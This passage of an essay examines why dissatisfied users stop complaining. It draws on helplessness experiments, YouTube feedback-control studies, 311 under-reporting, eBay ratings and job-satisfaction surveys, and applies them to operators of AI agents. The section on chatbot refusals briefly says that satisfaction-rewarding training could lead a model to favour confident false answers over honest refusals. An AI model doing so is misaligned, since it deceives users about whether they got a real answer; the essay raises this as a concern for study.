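Receiving shocks is very different from seeking a refund, though. Passivity lasts only two or three days in rats, but when Seligman and Maier put their six most passive dogs from the 1967 experiment back in the same box a week later, five failed every trial. Having control also failed to protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel by habit. Baratta and colleagues call their own application of the findings to human therapy speculative, and an irritating chat is much milder than prolonged trauma.

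### Resistance, then silence

Neither version of the theory explains why a customer might complain more loudly before he goes quiet. In 1975 the psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed that people who expect to control something and find they can't at first become angry and try harder, a response called reactance. As the failures continue, they expect less and less control, until they give up. Wortman and Brehm predicted that people who initially expected the most control would resist the longest.

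Giving up can follow from a simple rule. Suppose a customer estimates *p* as the share of her remembered complaints that succeeded, and complains whenever *p* is above 0.3, the threshold for the bank's customer with no worthwhile exit. Suppose also that the company ignores every complaint she sends.

| Complaints she remembers at the start | Starting *p* | Complaints she makes before stopping |
|---|---|---|
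| 1 success, 3 failures | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 0.8 | 9 |

The second customer behaves like Tom. Her estimate falls from a half to a third to a quarter, and she stops after two complaints. The third is like the immunised dogs and keeps complaining much longer. A company with a hundred customers like the second, all affected by the same fault every week, would receive a hundred complaints in each of the first two weeks and none after that. The log would look as if somebody had repaired the fault at the end of week two.

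Under this rule, a customer's willingness to complain can only fall. Wortman and Brehm propose that it rises before it falls, so complaints should be angrier or more insistent in the second week than in the first. A model that can see a customer's earlier chats could use this pattern, because a sharp message followed by a curt one would suggest resignation more strongly than a curt message alone.

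Some experiments fit the whole sequence. In *Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems*, undergraduates got one unsolvable problem, four or none, and then a different task. After one problem, students who tended to blame themselves for bad events were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed outside causes, and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and did worse. This is the rise and fall that Wortman and Brehm predicted, but the study compared different students after different numbers of problems and didn't follow any one student from anger to giving up.

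Among Hiroto's students whose button had no effect, those who generally believed that they controlled what happened to them pressed it a median of 21 times, compared with 5.5 for those who attributed more to luck or other people. The first group also acted faster in the later test. This is a smaller piece of evidence for the prediction that people who expect more control resist longer, although such people may simply be more active.

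The sociologist Thoits describes a continuing debate over whether uncontrollable stress makes people give up or try harder, and calls the experimental findings inconsistent. Wortman and Brehm can explain both outcomes, since they expect people to try harder after a few failures and give up after many. But almost any result will fit their account unless researchers can say in advance how many failures it takes to make people give up. Three impossible puzzles weren't enough in Hiroto and Seligman's study, while the rule in the table puts the limit anywhere from zero to nine.

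Psychologists have also disputed what the human studies measured. Some argued that students who fail early then try less to protect their self-esteem, since a poor result hurts less if they hardly tried. *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes* (Silver, Wortman and Klos, 1982) replied to a series of articles that questioned whether people have to notice their lack of control, or explain it to themselves, for their performance to suffer. If they don't, a customer might go quiet after several failures without having any belief about *p* that an interviewer could ask her about.

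None of these experiments measured complaining, either. A student who slides a knob is trying to fix the problem herself, whereas a customer who complains is asking someone else to fix it. A person may well give up on one and keep doing the other.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a randomised study of a deployed AI system, the recommender that chooses videos for each YouTube user. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned them to groups in which the button sent YouTube one of the site's existing forms of rejection, which were a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to delete the video from their watch history. As in Seligman and Maier's design, one group's action had no effect,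 because their button sent nothing. Another group saw no button. The data came from 22,722 people, 6,147 of whom rejected at least one video, and covered December 2021 to June 2022.

Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgments assessed the rest. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, even the most effective control prevented less than half of bad recommendations. For the pairs that people judged, Tubefilter (2022) gives bad-recommendation rates of 35 per cent for both the dislike and "Not interested" buttons, 28 per cent for deleting the video from the history, and 22 per cent for "Don't recommend channel". These rates are useful only for comparing the controls, because Mozilla chose most of the pairs to cover a wide range of similarity.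 Across all recommendations, the rate was about 2.3 per cent for people given a button that did nothing.

YouTube rejected the criticism and, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, replied that Mozilla's method didn't account for how the controls work.

The low overall rate suggests why people might feel helpless even when a button has some effect. Psychologists measure control as the difference between an outcome's probability when a person acts and when they don't. Without any feedback, about 4 in every 1,000 later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 1 in 1,000 after "Don't recommend channel". That is a large proportional drop, but a user would have to look through hundreds of thumbnails to notice it, and might still see the unwanted channel. Bad recommendations also became rarer over time in every group, so someone whose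 button did nothing could have seen her feed improve and wrongly credited the button.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 users and reported the answers in *‘Nothing changed’*. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3 per cent felt that doing so made no difference, 27.6 per cent saw a change and 23.0 per cent had mixed experiences. One respondent wrote that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". Another felt "punished for proactively trying" to change it.

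Most of those who described their efforts hadn't given up the way a passive dog does, and only five responses mentioned abandoning the site. Of those who had taken steps to control their recommendations, 78.3 per cent mentioned YouTube's own feedback tools or settings, often alongside other tactics. There were 224 mentions of avoiding or ignoring certain videos, 184 of using the search bar to steer the recommender, and 73 of opening a separate account. Some people avoided videos they wanted to watch for fear of getting more of the same, much as people learn to phrase requests so that a voice assistant can handle them. YouTube would record someone who used only these tactics as an active user who hadn't touched its feedback tools or settings.

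These proportions can't be applied to YouTube users in general, because the study recruited from the group most likely to still be trying to change their recommendations. Mozilla acknowledges that many of its volunteers probably came with complaints. People who had completely given up on changing their recommendations would have had little reason to install an extension for that purpose, and people who had left YouTube would have had even less.

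Mozilla's study does show that some dissatisfied people stay quiet when giving feedback takes more effort. Users with the extra button, which needed one click instead of at least two, gave feedback about 80 times for every 1,000 videos they watched, compared with 37 for users without it. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people clicked far more than everyone else. When Mozilla left out people who had given feedback more than fifty times, the figures were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. An operator who saw only the lower figure would have missed more than half of the objections people were willing to make.

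Mozilla logged the time of every press, so it could have come closer to testing helplessness by checking whether people whose button did nothing stopped pressing it sooner than people whose button worked. Its published findings instead compare the recommendations that followed and the overall amount of feedback. The test would still have been imperfect, because everyone could also use YouTube's own buttons.

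*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), a later audit, reached a more favourable conclusion about one of the controls. Researchers had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try repeatedly to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video. The homepage figure is compatible with Mozilla's results, because Mozilla also found the controls somewhat more effective on the homepage, and the audit's accounts began full of one topic and then used the same method over and over. Unlike a program, a person who clicks three times and sees little change may get discouraged, and can't tell whether the button is useless or needs thirty clicks.

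The same researchers surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Of those who knew about the button, 82.8 per cent said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. The average rating of its effectiveness was 3.42 out of 5, a less critical assessment than Mozilla's volunteers gave.

YouTube has since changed the controls. In December 2025 it was testing a single thumbs-down button for Shorts, placed in a menu, that combined "Dislike" and "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). YouTube now also lets people describe the feed they want in a written prompt. This may make it easier for them to tell whether their request had any effect, because they can compare the feed with what they asked for.

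### Repeated refusals by a chatbot

A language model that repeatedly declines to answer might seem like the dead button. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 responses. Some were correct, some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and in four of the five conditions some were refusals. The refusals were rare or frequent, and came with or without a reason, such as conflicting information.

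People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with hallucinations, and least with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations less accurate than the correct answers. Giving a reason made rare refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. Refusing some questions did not lead people to judge the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

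Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction with each response, its perceived accuracy and the overall rating of the system, but not whether people gave up. Participants evaluated responses that the researchers had prepared, so the results can't show whether a user who had met five refusals would rephrase her question, complain or stop asking. They do show that satisfaction drops while people are still being asked for ratings. Outside an experiment, a resigned user has usually stopped giving ratings by that point. The results also show how training that rewards satisfaction could favour a false answer over an honest refusal, so that users who would have known they had no answer would, like Ines, be unaware of it.

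Testing whether ordinary users of AI learn to keep quiet would require combining the parts that these studies kept separate. Researchers could give two groups a support agent that occasionally makes mistakes, along with a button marked "this is wrong". In the first group, pressing the button would bring a corrected answer. Each person in the second group would be paired with someone in the first and would get corrections whenever their partner did, whether or not they pressed the button themselves. A third group would use an agent that made no mistakes. A week later, everyone would switch to a different agent with a few planted errors and a working button. The researchers would count who pressed it and ask everyone else whether they had noticed the errors, whether they minded, and whether they had expected the button to help. The answers would distinguish between people like Ines, Paul and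 Tom, who had behaved identically. Unlike the dogs, participants would also have to be free to leave for good, as customers are, and the researchers would need to contact those who did.

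## Field data: who complains and who does not

Unlike a researcher who plants faults in an experiment, city officials and marketplace operators don't know how many faults there are. They learn only about the ones people report, and most people report nothing. Researchers who study hotlines and online auctions have still found ways to estimate how many problems the silent people had.

### The 90-9-1 rule

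In an October 2006 column, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen wrote that in most online communities 90 per cent of users only read, 9 per cent contribute from time to time, and 1 per cent supply almost everything (copied to a mailing list in Slade, 2007, *Jakob Nielsen on Participation Inequality on the Web*). This is the best-known formula for participation inequality. Nielsen warned companies that customer feedback gathered from the web would therefore come from an unrepresentative sample.

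His figures varied in quality. Wikipedia's thousand most active editors made about two thirds of its edits, and a book that had sold thousands of copies on Amazon had twelve reviews. But participation was much less lopsided in the largest study he cited, which covered more than two million messages on the discussion network Usenet. The most active 3 per cent of posters wrote 25 per cent of the messages, and people who posted only once wrote 27 per cent. The study counted only people who had posted, so it couldn't show how many only read.

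*The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) tested the rule on support forums for drinking, depression, panic and smoking. The top 1 per cent of the 63,990 members wrote 73.6 per cent of the posts, and the bottom 90 per cent wrote 1.7 per cent. This supports Nielsen's claim that a few people write most of the posts. It doesn't confirm his estimate that 90 per cent of members are lurkers, because van Mierlo ranked the members and cut the list at 1 and 10 per cent, which fixed the group sizes in advance. 19.4 per cent of members had posted at least once, and about half of those fell into the group he called lurkers.

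Other communities depart further from the rule. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports that 60 to 70 per cent of registered users in two British forums for people with lung conditions never posted. In a 774-member Facebook group described in *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination*, 59.7 per cent had joined a discussion, though five people had written a quarter of the posts. *Twitter Trends for Celiac Disease and the Gluten-Free Diet* covers only people who had tweeted under one of two hashtags. The least active 90 per cent of them wrote between 36 and 49 per cent of the posts. An operator can expect a small minority to dominate its feedback, but would have to measure how small that minority is.

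None of these figures shows what the silent members thought. Some were probably getting what they came for. Van Mierlo mentions an earlier finding that lurkers in the panic forum completed more sessions of its online therapy than the people who posted. But *Online discussions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a four-week experiment with 520 people on Reddit in which those who found the discussion toxic were more likely to stay silent. Among those who did comment, though, people who found it toxic commented more.

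### Repeat reports of one fallen branch

New York's 311 hotline takes more than three million reports a year about potholes, fallen trees and other problems that aren't emergencies. Few calls from a neighbourhood may mean that it has few problems, or that its residents don't report them. Some researchers dealt with this by assuming that problems were equally common everywhere, and others by estimating the number of problems from outside data. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, needed only the reports themselves, because several people often report the same problem.

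The first report shows that a branch has fallen. Liu and colleagues count the further reports about that branch until the city inspects or deals with it, or until a fixed limit, which is 100 days in their main analysis. They divide that count by the number of days to get the rate at which people in the neighbourhood report a branch they could all see. They leave out the first report because a branch enters the data only if somebody reports it, so counting that report would make every neighbourhood look more likely to report than it is.

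Suppose ten fallen branches in one neighbourhood spend a total of 40 days between first report and inspection, and draw 20 repeat reports in that time, or 0.5 per branch per day. If reports arrive at a constant average rate, the mean wait for any report, including the first, is 1 divided by that rate, or 2 days. In a second neighbourhood, ten branches spend a total of 100 days awaiting inspection and draw 10 repeat reports, or 0.1 per branch per day, so a branch there lies for an average of 10 days before anyone reports it. The city can estimate both waits without knowing when any of the branches fell.

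The same model gives the share of problems that are never reported. If reports of a branch arrive at a rate of λ a day, the chance that nobody reports it in *T* days is *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. If a neighbour clears each branch away after ten days, that chance is under 1 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 37 per cent in the second. The city would therefore hear of about 63 branches whether 63 had fallen in the first neighbourhood or 100 in the second.

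The method assumes that people report a branch at the same rate before and after the first call, and independently of one another. Someone who sees a traffic cone beside the branch may assume the city already knows. Repeat reports would then come more slowly than first reports, and the method would overestimate the wait. Liu and colleagues also had to allow for incidents that draw only one report, such as a resident's personal request for pruning. Their main model puts 66 per cent of incidents in this class, so the estimated rates come largely from the other third. Their results were similar without this allowance.

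Liu and colleagues checked their predictions of reporting delays using data from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with about 200 on a usual day. Most of the damage must have happened within a few hours, so they knew roughly how long each report had been delayed. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). For individual incidents, it was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at identifying which kinds of problem take longest to be reported than at estimating the delay for a particular fallen branch.

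The main New York data were 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. People reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees. They were slowest to report roots that had grown into sewers or pavements, which residents often can't see.

| Problem | Estimated wait in Manhattan | Estimated wait in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
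| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition, medium risk score | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition, low risk score | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of richer and better-educated neighbourhoods reported comparable problems faster. When each characteristic was analysed separately, neighbourhoods one standard deviation above average in income per head had a reporting rate about 5 per cent higher, and those one standard deviation above average in their share of college graduates had a rate about 4 per cent higher. The rate was also higher where more residents were white and lower where more were Black, but it had no clear association with poverty. Population density had the strongest association of these, with a rate about 8 per cent higher per standard deviation, presumably because more people walk past each tree.

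Each of these differences is small, but neighbourhoods also differ in ways these characteristics don't capture. Liu and colleagues estimated reporting rates for each census tract separately and found that people in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. Counting problems per tree would not have revealed this, because people in tracts with more recorded problems tended, if anything, to report slightly more slowly.

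The Chicago data covered about 949,000 requests about streets and water. People there again reported urgent problems fastest, above all open fire hydrants. Reporting was again faster in dense neighbourhoods and slower where more residents were Black, but some other associations differed from those in New York.

The method suits public problems, which strangers come across separately. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat, and Tom's missing refund is private too. But when an AI agent gives many customers the same wrong answer, the error is more like a public problem such as a fallen branch. Once a few complaints have revealed it, the operator can search its logs for every conversation that contained the wrong answer. It can then count how many of those customers complained, which gives the complaint rate, at least for that kind of error.

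### Cold flats

A flat without heating is a private problem, so few people outside the building will report it. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) studied heating and hot-water complaints in *Equity in 311 Reporting*. They trained a model on the heating violations that New York recorded between 2013 and 2016, using facts about each building such as its age, value, boiler type and owner. The model predicted which of about 140,000 blocks of rented flats would have a violation in the winter of 2016–17, and the researchers compared its predictions with tenants' complaints.

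| | No violation predicted | Violation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 98,526 buildings | 19,317 buildings |
| At least one complaint | 7,498 buildings | 14,652 buildings |

Kontokosta and colleagues counted 19,317 buildings (13.8 per cent of the total) with a predicted violation but no complaint, which they call under-reporting, and 7,498 (5.4 per cent) with a complaint but no predicted violation, which they call over-reporting. Under-reporting buildings were in neighbourhoods with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment, more residents from ethnic minorities and more people who spoke limited English. Over-reporting was more common where residents were richer, older and more likely to be graduates.

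Tenants complained in 43 per cent of the buildings where the model predicted a violation and in 7 per cent of the rest, so the predictions did carry information. But the model predicted violations in 24 per cent of buildings, whereas the city had recorded them in about 5 per cent over the three previous winters. Many of the "under-reporting" buildings may have been warm. The model could also have missed cold buildings. If inspectors mostly visit buildings whose tenants have complained, then buildings full of silent tenants have few recorded violations, and a model trained on those records will predict few violations there. The study is better evidence that complaint habits differ between neighbourhoods than of how many cold tenants kept quiet.

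Unlike a complaint about a tree, a complaint about heating also accuses a landlord, who may be able to make the tenant's life harder. In the tree data, people in neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents reported slightly faster than average, while in the heating data, a larger Hispanic and other minority population was associated with under-reporting. The two studies measured different things, so this is only a hint, but some tenants who are willing to call 311 about a branch may be afraid to call about their landlord.

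### Missing ratings on eBay

Traders on eBay had a similar reason for caution in the early 2000s, when buyer and seller could rate each other after each sale and either could retaliate for a bad rating. About 99 per cent of ratings were positive. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (working paper, 2006; final version in *Management Science*, 2008), Dellarocas and Wood asked how many of the traders who left no rating had been unhappy. They used 51,062 auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left a rating after 68 per cent of these sales and sellers after 77 per cent.

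Morandi and Viswanathan showed that an operator with only thumbs up and thumbs down has more unknowns than counts. eBay's data are richer because the buyer and seller could each leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, or none, which makes sixteen possible combinations. Dellarocas and Wood assumed that traders either rated honestly or stayed silent, and that a neutral rating meant mild dissatisfaction. This gave them sixteen equations and fifteen unknowns, enough to estimate both how often trades went badly and how often people reported it.

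Much of the information comes from sales that neither party rated. If the two parties had kept silent independently of each other, about 3,700 sales would have had no rating, but 6,026 had none. One party was therefore more likely to stay silent when the other did, and in the basic model this is largely because both were mildly dissatisfied.

Another possible explanation is that traders return favours. Some buyers may post praise only if the seller has praised them first. Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a second model that also used the timing of each rating. A positive rating from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers posted one of their own. The second model allowed for this and still gave much the same levels of satisfaction as the first.

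| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of rating if the seller hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

Most of the very dissatisfied buyers spoke up, though there were so few of them that the true share could be anywhere from about 52 to 97 per cent. Nearly all the unreported dissatisfaction was mild. This suggests that silent users are generally not people who were badly wronged and have given up hope, at least in a market where a rating takes a minute and other buyers will read it.

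Silence can also be strong evidence of dissatisfaction. By the simpler model's estimates, 815 of every 1,000 buyers were satisfied and 143 of those said nothing, while 185 were dissatisfied and about 178 of those said nothing. So 55 per cent of silent buyers were dissatisfied, compared with about 19 per cent of all buyers. In the examples built on complaint rates, silent users were slightly less likely to be dissatisfied than users overall, because satisfied users never spoke. On eBay most satisfied buyers posted praise, so buyers who said nothing were more likely to be dissatisfied. Few people click a button to thank a support agent, and an operator whose contented users rarely give ratings can't infer dissatisfaction from silence in this way.

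The weak point is the assumption that traders give honest feedback. Both models count a mildly disappointed buyer as satisfied if he posts praise in the hope of getting some back, so the true rate of dissatisfaction would be higher than the estimated 20 per cent. The estimate would be too high if pairs of satisfied traders kept silent together for some reason that the models leave out.

Fear of retaliation kept some dissatisfied eBay buyers from posting feedback. A seller could rate a sale only once, so a buyer who had already received a positive rating was safe. After receiving one, very dissatisfied buyers posted at about two and a half times their previous rate. Mildly dissatisfied buyers posted at about a third of theirs, apparently because they didn't want to criticize a seller who had praised them. Some buyers therefore stayed silent out of fear and others out of courtesy, and neither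 motive requires a belief that complaining is useless.

Dellarocas and Wood urged eBay to publish the number of each trader's sales that had received no rating. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis later applied the idea in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015). They found that buyers complained to eBay much more often than they left negative ratings, so even buyers who had complained could be missing from the negative ratings. To account for unrated sales, they divided each seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's sales and called this the "effective percent positive".

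If two eBay sellers have each received 99 positive ratings and one negative, eBay's usual percentage is 99 for both. The effective percentage, which is the share of all sales that received a positive rating, is 82.5 if a seller has made 120 sales and 49.5 if the seller has made 200. Across Dellarocas and Wood's coin auctions, the usual percentage for sellers would be 99 and the effective percentage 67.

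Nosko and Tadelis then tested the measure in a large randomised experiment. eBay's search engine gave extra weight to sellers with a high effective percentage for some buyers, and used the ordinary ranking for others. Buyers never saw the score. Buyers whose results favoured the high-scoring sellers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

This is better evidence than a statistical model alone can provide, because ranking sellers by silence should have made no difference if silence had reflected only how busy buyers were. Busy and shy buyers presumably buy from good and bad sellers alike, so their habits largely cancel out when sellers are compared. An operator could run a similar test by randomly assigning users to two versions of an AI agent. If both versions draw the same number of complaints but one draws far less praise per conversation, the difference can't come from the users' habits.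 This would show a difference between the versions, but not which of the silent users had been let down.

### Resigned, busy or unaware of the hotline

Two neighbourhoods could both report a fallen branch at a rate of 0.1 a day for different reasons. In one, few residents have heard of 311. In the other, everyone knows the number, but many have stopped calling because the city took months to come last time. The repeat reports would be identical. A reporting rate reflects every step before a call, including noticing the problem. Liu and colleagues don't settle what causes the differences, but say likely causes include access and trust in government.

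Differences between groups don't show whether silence is resignation either. Limited English may keep a tenant from complaining because she can't explain the fault, because she fears the landlord, or because an earlier call in poor English got her nowhere. Both hotline studies also describe neighbourhoods, and the residents who keep quiet may not be typical of their neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues found that people reported faster in tracts where more people voted. Distrust of government could discourage both reporting and voting, but so could a lack of free time.

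If slow service taught people not to call, we would expect residents to report problems slowly wherever the city responded slowly. Queens fits that pattern. The most dangerous tree problems there took up to 14 days from occurrence to repair, compared with 2 in Manhattan, and residents were slow to report them. But Bronx residents reported such problems quickly even though the city was slow to deal with them. Five boroughs are far too few to decide the question, and slow reporting is part of the delay in Queens, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that resignation explains most of the missing calls.

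Like the shop's customers, these residents need different remedies. Advertising or interpreters might help some, but not someone who has already rung four times about the same tree. Sending inspectors to neighbourhoods with low reporting rates works whatever the cause. New York's parks department was considering this, along with giving priority to problems that had probably waited longest before anyone reported them. If the operator of an AI agent can't tell why users are silent, it could likewise check a sample of conversations without complaints for errors and correct any it finds.

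Data like the parks department's could help to isolate resignation. The department gave Liu and colleagues anonymised codes for callers, which they used to remove repeat reports by the same person. The same codes could show what people do after a first call. Some callers get a prompt repair, while others with an equally dangerous tree wait months because of how inspectors' rounds happen to be scheduled. All of them know the number and have had the time and English to call once. If those who waited are less likely to call about the next problem on their street, the most likely reason is what they learned from the first call. An operator could make the same comparison between customers whose first complaint to an AI agent got results and customers like Tom, provided it could also tell which of them later had another fault. People who have never called leave no such history, so somebody would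 have to ask them why.

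## Surveys: people who report satisfaction after expecting less

An operator who wants to know why people are silent can ask them. If an interviewer called Tom today, he would probably say that the shop had let him down. But if he keeps buying from it and, after a year of slow refunds, comes to see a five-week wait as normal, he may honestly answer "satisfied" when the shop asks how satisfied he is, just as Maria would.

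### Satisfied with less

In the 1970s the psychologist Agnes Bruggemann and her Swiss colleagues tried to explain why so many employees say they like their jobs. Between 60 and 90 per cent typically do, according to *Different Forms of Job Satisfaction*, a review of her model by Unterrainer, Jeppesen and Jønsson (2013). Even car assembly workers with monotonous jobs and little chance to talk to anyone have reported high satisfaction.

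Bruggemann proposed that an employee compares what the job offers with what she wants from it. If the job falls short, the gap can close because the job improves or because she wants less. With invented scores out of ten:

| | What the job offers | What she wants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| The job improves | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| She lowers her aspirations | 5 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary satisfaction question measures only the last column. Bruggemann got six types by also looking at what people do with their aspirations after the comparison, and at whether those who are still dissatisfied try to solve the problem.

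| Type | First comparison | What the employee does next |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive satisfaction | The job meets her needs | Raises her aspirations and looks for more |
| Stabilised satisfaction | The job meets her needs | Keeps her aspirations where they are |
| Resigned satisfaction | The job falls short | Lowers her aspirations and feels satisfied again |
| Constructive dissatisfaction | The job falls short | Keeps her aspirations and tries to fix the problem |
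| Fixated dissatisfaction | The job falls short | Keeps her aspirations but sees nothing she can do |
| Pseudo-satisfaction | The job falls short | Keeps her aspirations but denies or distorts the problem |

Tom's current state is closest to fixated dissatisfaction. He still thinks a refund should take ten days, but he has stopped trying to get one. He won't have what Bruggemann called resigned satisfaction until next year, when he has lowered his standard. A satisfaction survey would detect his dissatisfaction now, if he answered it, but next year it would count him as a happy customer.

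Bruggemann wrote a twelve-item questionnaire to identify five of the types, leaving out pseudo-satisfaction because she doubted that anyone could measure it. One item covered overall satisfaction, two well-being at work, two changes in aspirations, and seven the types themselves. Later studies classified between 25 and 45 per cent of employees as resigned but satisfied. If 80 employees in 100 say they are satisfied and 30 of them are resigned, only 50 are satisfied in the way their manager probably assumes.

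Most studies that used the questionnaire failed to find all of Bruggemann's types, and several found types that Bruggemann hadn't predicted. The psychologist André Büssing called one of these "resigned dissatisfaction", in which people want less but are still dissatisfied. He doubted that a questionnaire alone could capture how people adjust to a job, so he also interviewed them. He extended the model to include how much control people think they have over their work. *Different Forms of Work Satisfaction* reports preliminary support from interviews with 46 nurses.

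In Büssing's studies, nurses with stabilised satisfaction and nurses with resigned satisfaction gave similar answers about satisfaction, but the first group reported a lot of control and the second reported little. Perceived control was one of the four variables Büssing used to define the types, so this difference is partly built into the method. That weakens it as evidence that an operator could use perceived control to tell the two groups apart.

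Other findings don't depend on that definition. Employees with resigned satisfaction tend to be more irritable, have a less positive attitude to life, put in less effort and resist change more. Lowering their aspirations may have left some of the dissatisfaction in place, or gloomy people may choose gloomy-sounding answers on both questionnaires.

A more recent test, *Exploring Different Forms of Job (Dis)Satisfaction*, followed 892 German-speaking employees over five months. A statistical model sorted them into groups that matched most of Bruggemann's types, although it couldn't separate progressive from stabilised satisfaction. Resigned satisfaction was among the more stable types and constructive dissatisfaction was less stable, roughly as one would expect if people who try to fix a problem either succeed or give up. Overall satisfaction explained 13 to 51 per cent of the variation in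 well-being, motivation and performance, and knowing an employee's type added only 2 to 6 per cent. The types are therefore of little extra use to a manager who wants to predict well-being. They may still help a manager who wants to know whether high scores reflect good jobs, but the study didn't test this because it didn't measure how good the jobs were.

The mix of satisfaction types can also change when overall satisfaction barely does. *Swiss HR-Barometer 2024* (Grote and Staffelbach, 2024), a survey of 2,032 employees, found that job satisfaction had fallen slightly since 2022 but was still fairly high. Stabilised satisfaction had declined, though it remained the most common type, and resigned satisfaction had grown. The share of employees committed to improving their company had fallen.

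An operator's satisfaction scores for an AI agent can drift in the same way. If customers learn to expect less of chatbots, their ratings of an agent may rise every year even if it never improves.

### Wanting control and expecting none

Privacy surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people what they want and, separately, what they think they can get, rather than whether they are satisfied.

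Companies that collect personal data often argue that people who hand over their details for discounts accept the trade. In a 2015 survey of Americans, Turow, Hennessy and Draper found that most did not consider it a fair deal. More than half didn't want to lose control over their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Turow, who led the study, concluded that people gave up the data because they thought marketers would get it anyway. The companies had treated disclosure as consent, and the operator of an AI system might similarly treat users' silence as satisfaction.

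In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow gave the name "digital resignation" to the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. If they are right, asking customers to think more positively would be the wrong remedy, because their low expectations are accurate.

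Later surveys gave similar results. In *Americans Can't Consent* (2023), 80 per cent of respondents said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 80 per cent thought that what companies knew about them could harm them. At least 60 per cent must therefore have believed both.

Surveys can identify resigned people as those who want something and also think they can't have it, but separate totals for the two answers may show little about how many people gave both. If 60 per cent of customers want something and 60 per cent think they can't have it, anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent could be in both groups. An operator has to count the individuals who gave both answers.

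The pair of questions also has a weakness. It is easy to say you want control, and virtually everyone does, as the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* notes. If everyone agrees with the first statement, only the second distinguishes between respondents, and anyone who feels powerless counts as resigned. Someone like Paul, who would prefer his data to stay private but wouldn't spend five minutes protecting it, is grouped with someone who has tried every setting. Asking how much effort people would make if it were certain to work would separate them better.

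In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar pair of questions about AI. More than half wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and about six in ten thought they had little or none. If the shares were 55 and 60 per cent, as few as 15 per cent of adults could have given both answers. The questions also cover AI in general, including systems that people never chose to use, so the operator of a particular agent can't use them to work out how many of its customers have given up on it.

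### Bad experiences on Instagram

Few companies have published both how many users had a problem and how many reported it. Both figures for Instagram became public because an employee complained.

Arturo Bejar led Facebook's user-safety work until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee what he had written to Meta's executives two years earlier. In a given week, 51 per cent of surveyed users had a bad experience. Of those, 1 per cent reported the offending content, and of those who reported it, 2 per cent got it taken down. For every million users, this would mean:

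| In one week | Users |
|---|---|
| Had a bad experience | 510,000 |
| Reported it | 5,100 |
| Got the content removed | 102 |

Bejar (2023) gave the last figure in the original note as 0.02 per cent, the share of people with a bad experience who got something removed. In this table, about 0.5 per cent of all users complained. Almost 51 per cent of users who reported nothing had a bad experience, practically the same share as among users in general.

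These figures can't be combined so simply, though. Instagram (2024), a document made public through a lawsuit, describes the survey, which the company's researchers ran in June and July 2021. They asked each user about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22, and 51.6 per cent had met at least one of the five in the past week. The list included bullying, unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm, but also too many ads, app crashes and too few people seeing one's posts. Someone annoyed by a crash has no offending content to report, so dividing reports by all bad experiences makes people look more reluctant to complain than they are. On the other hand, because each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, the share who had met any of them was at least 51.6 per cent and probably higher.

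Question wording also mattered. The researchers asked about violent images "that bothered you" and nudity "that you didn't want to see", but they asked only whether people had seen anything false or misleading, so a person could say yes without having minded it.

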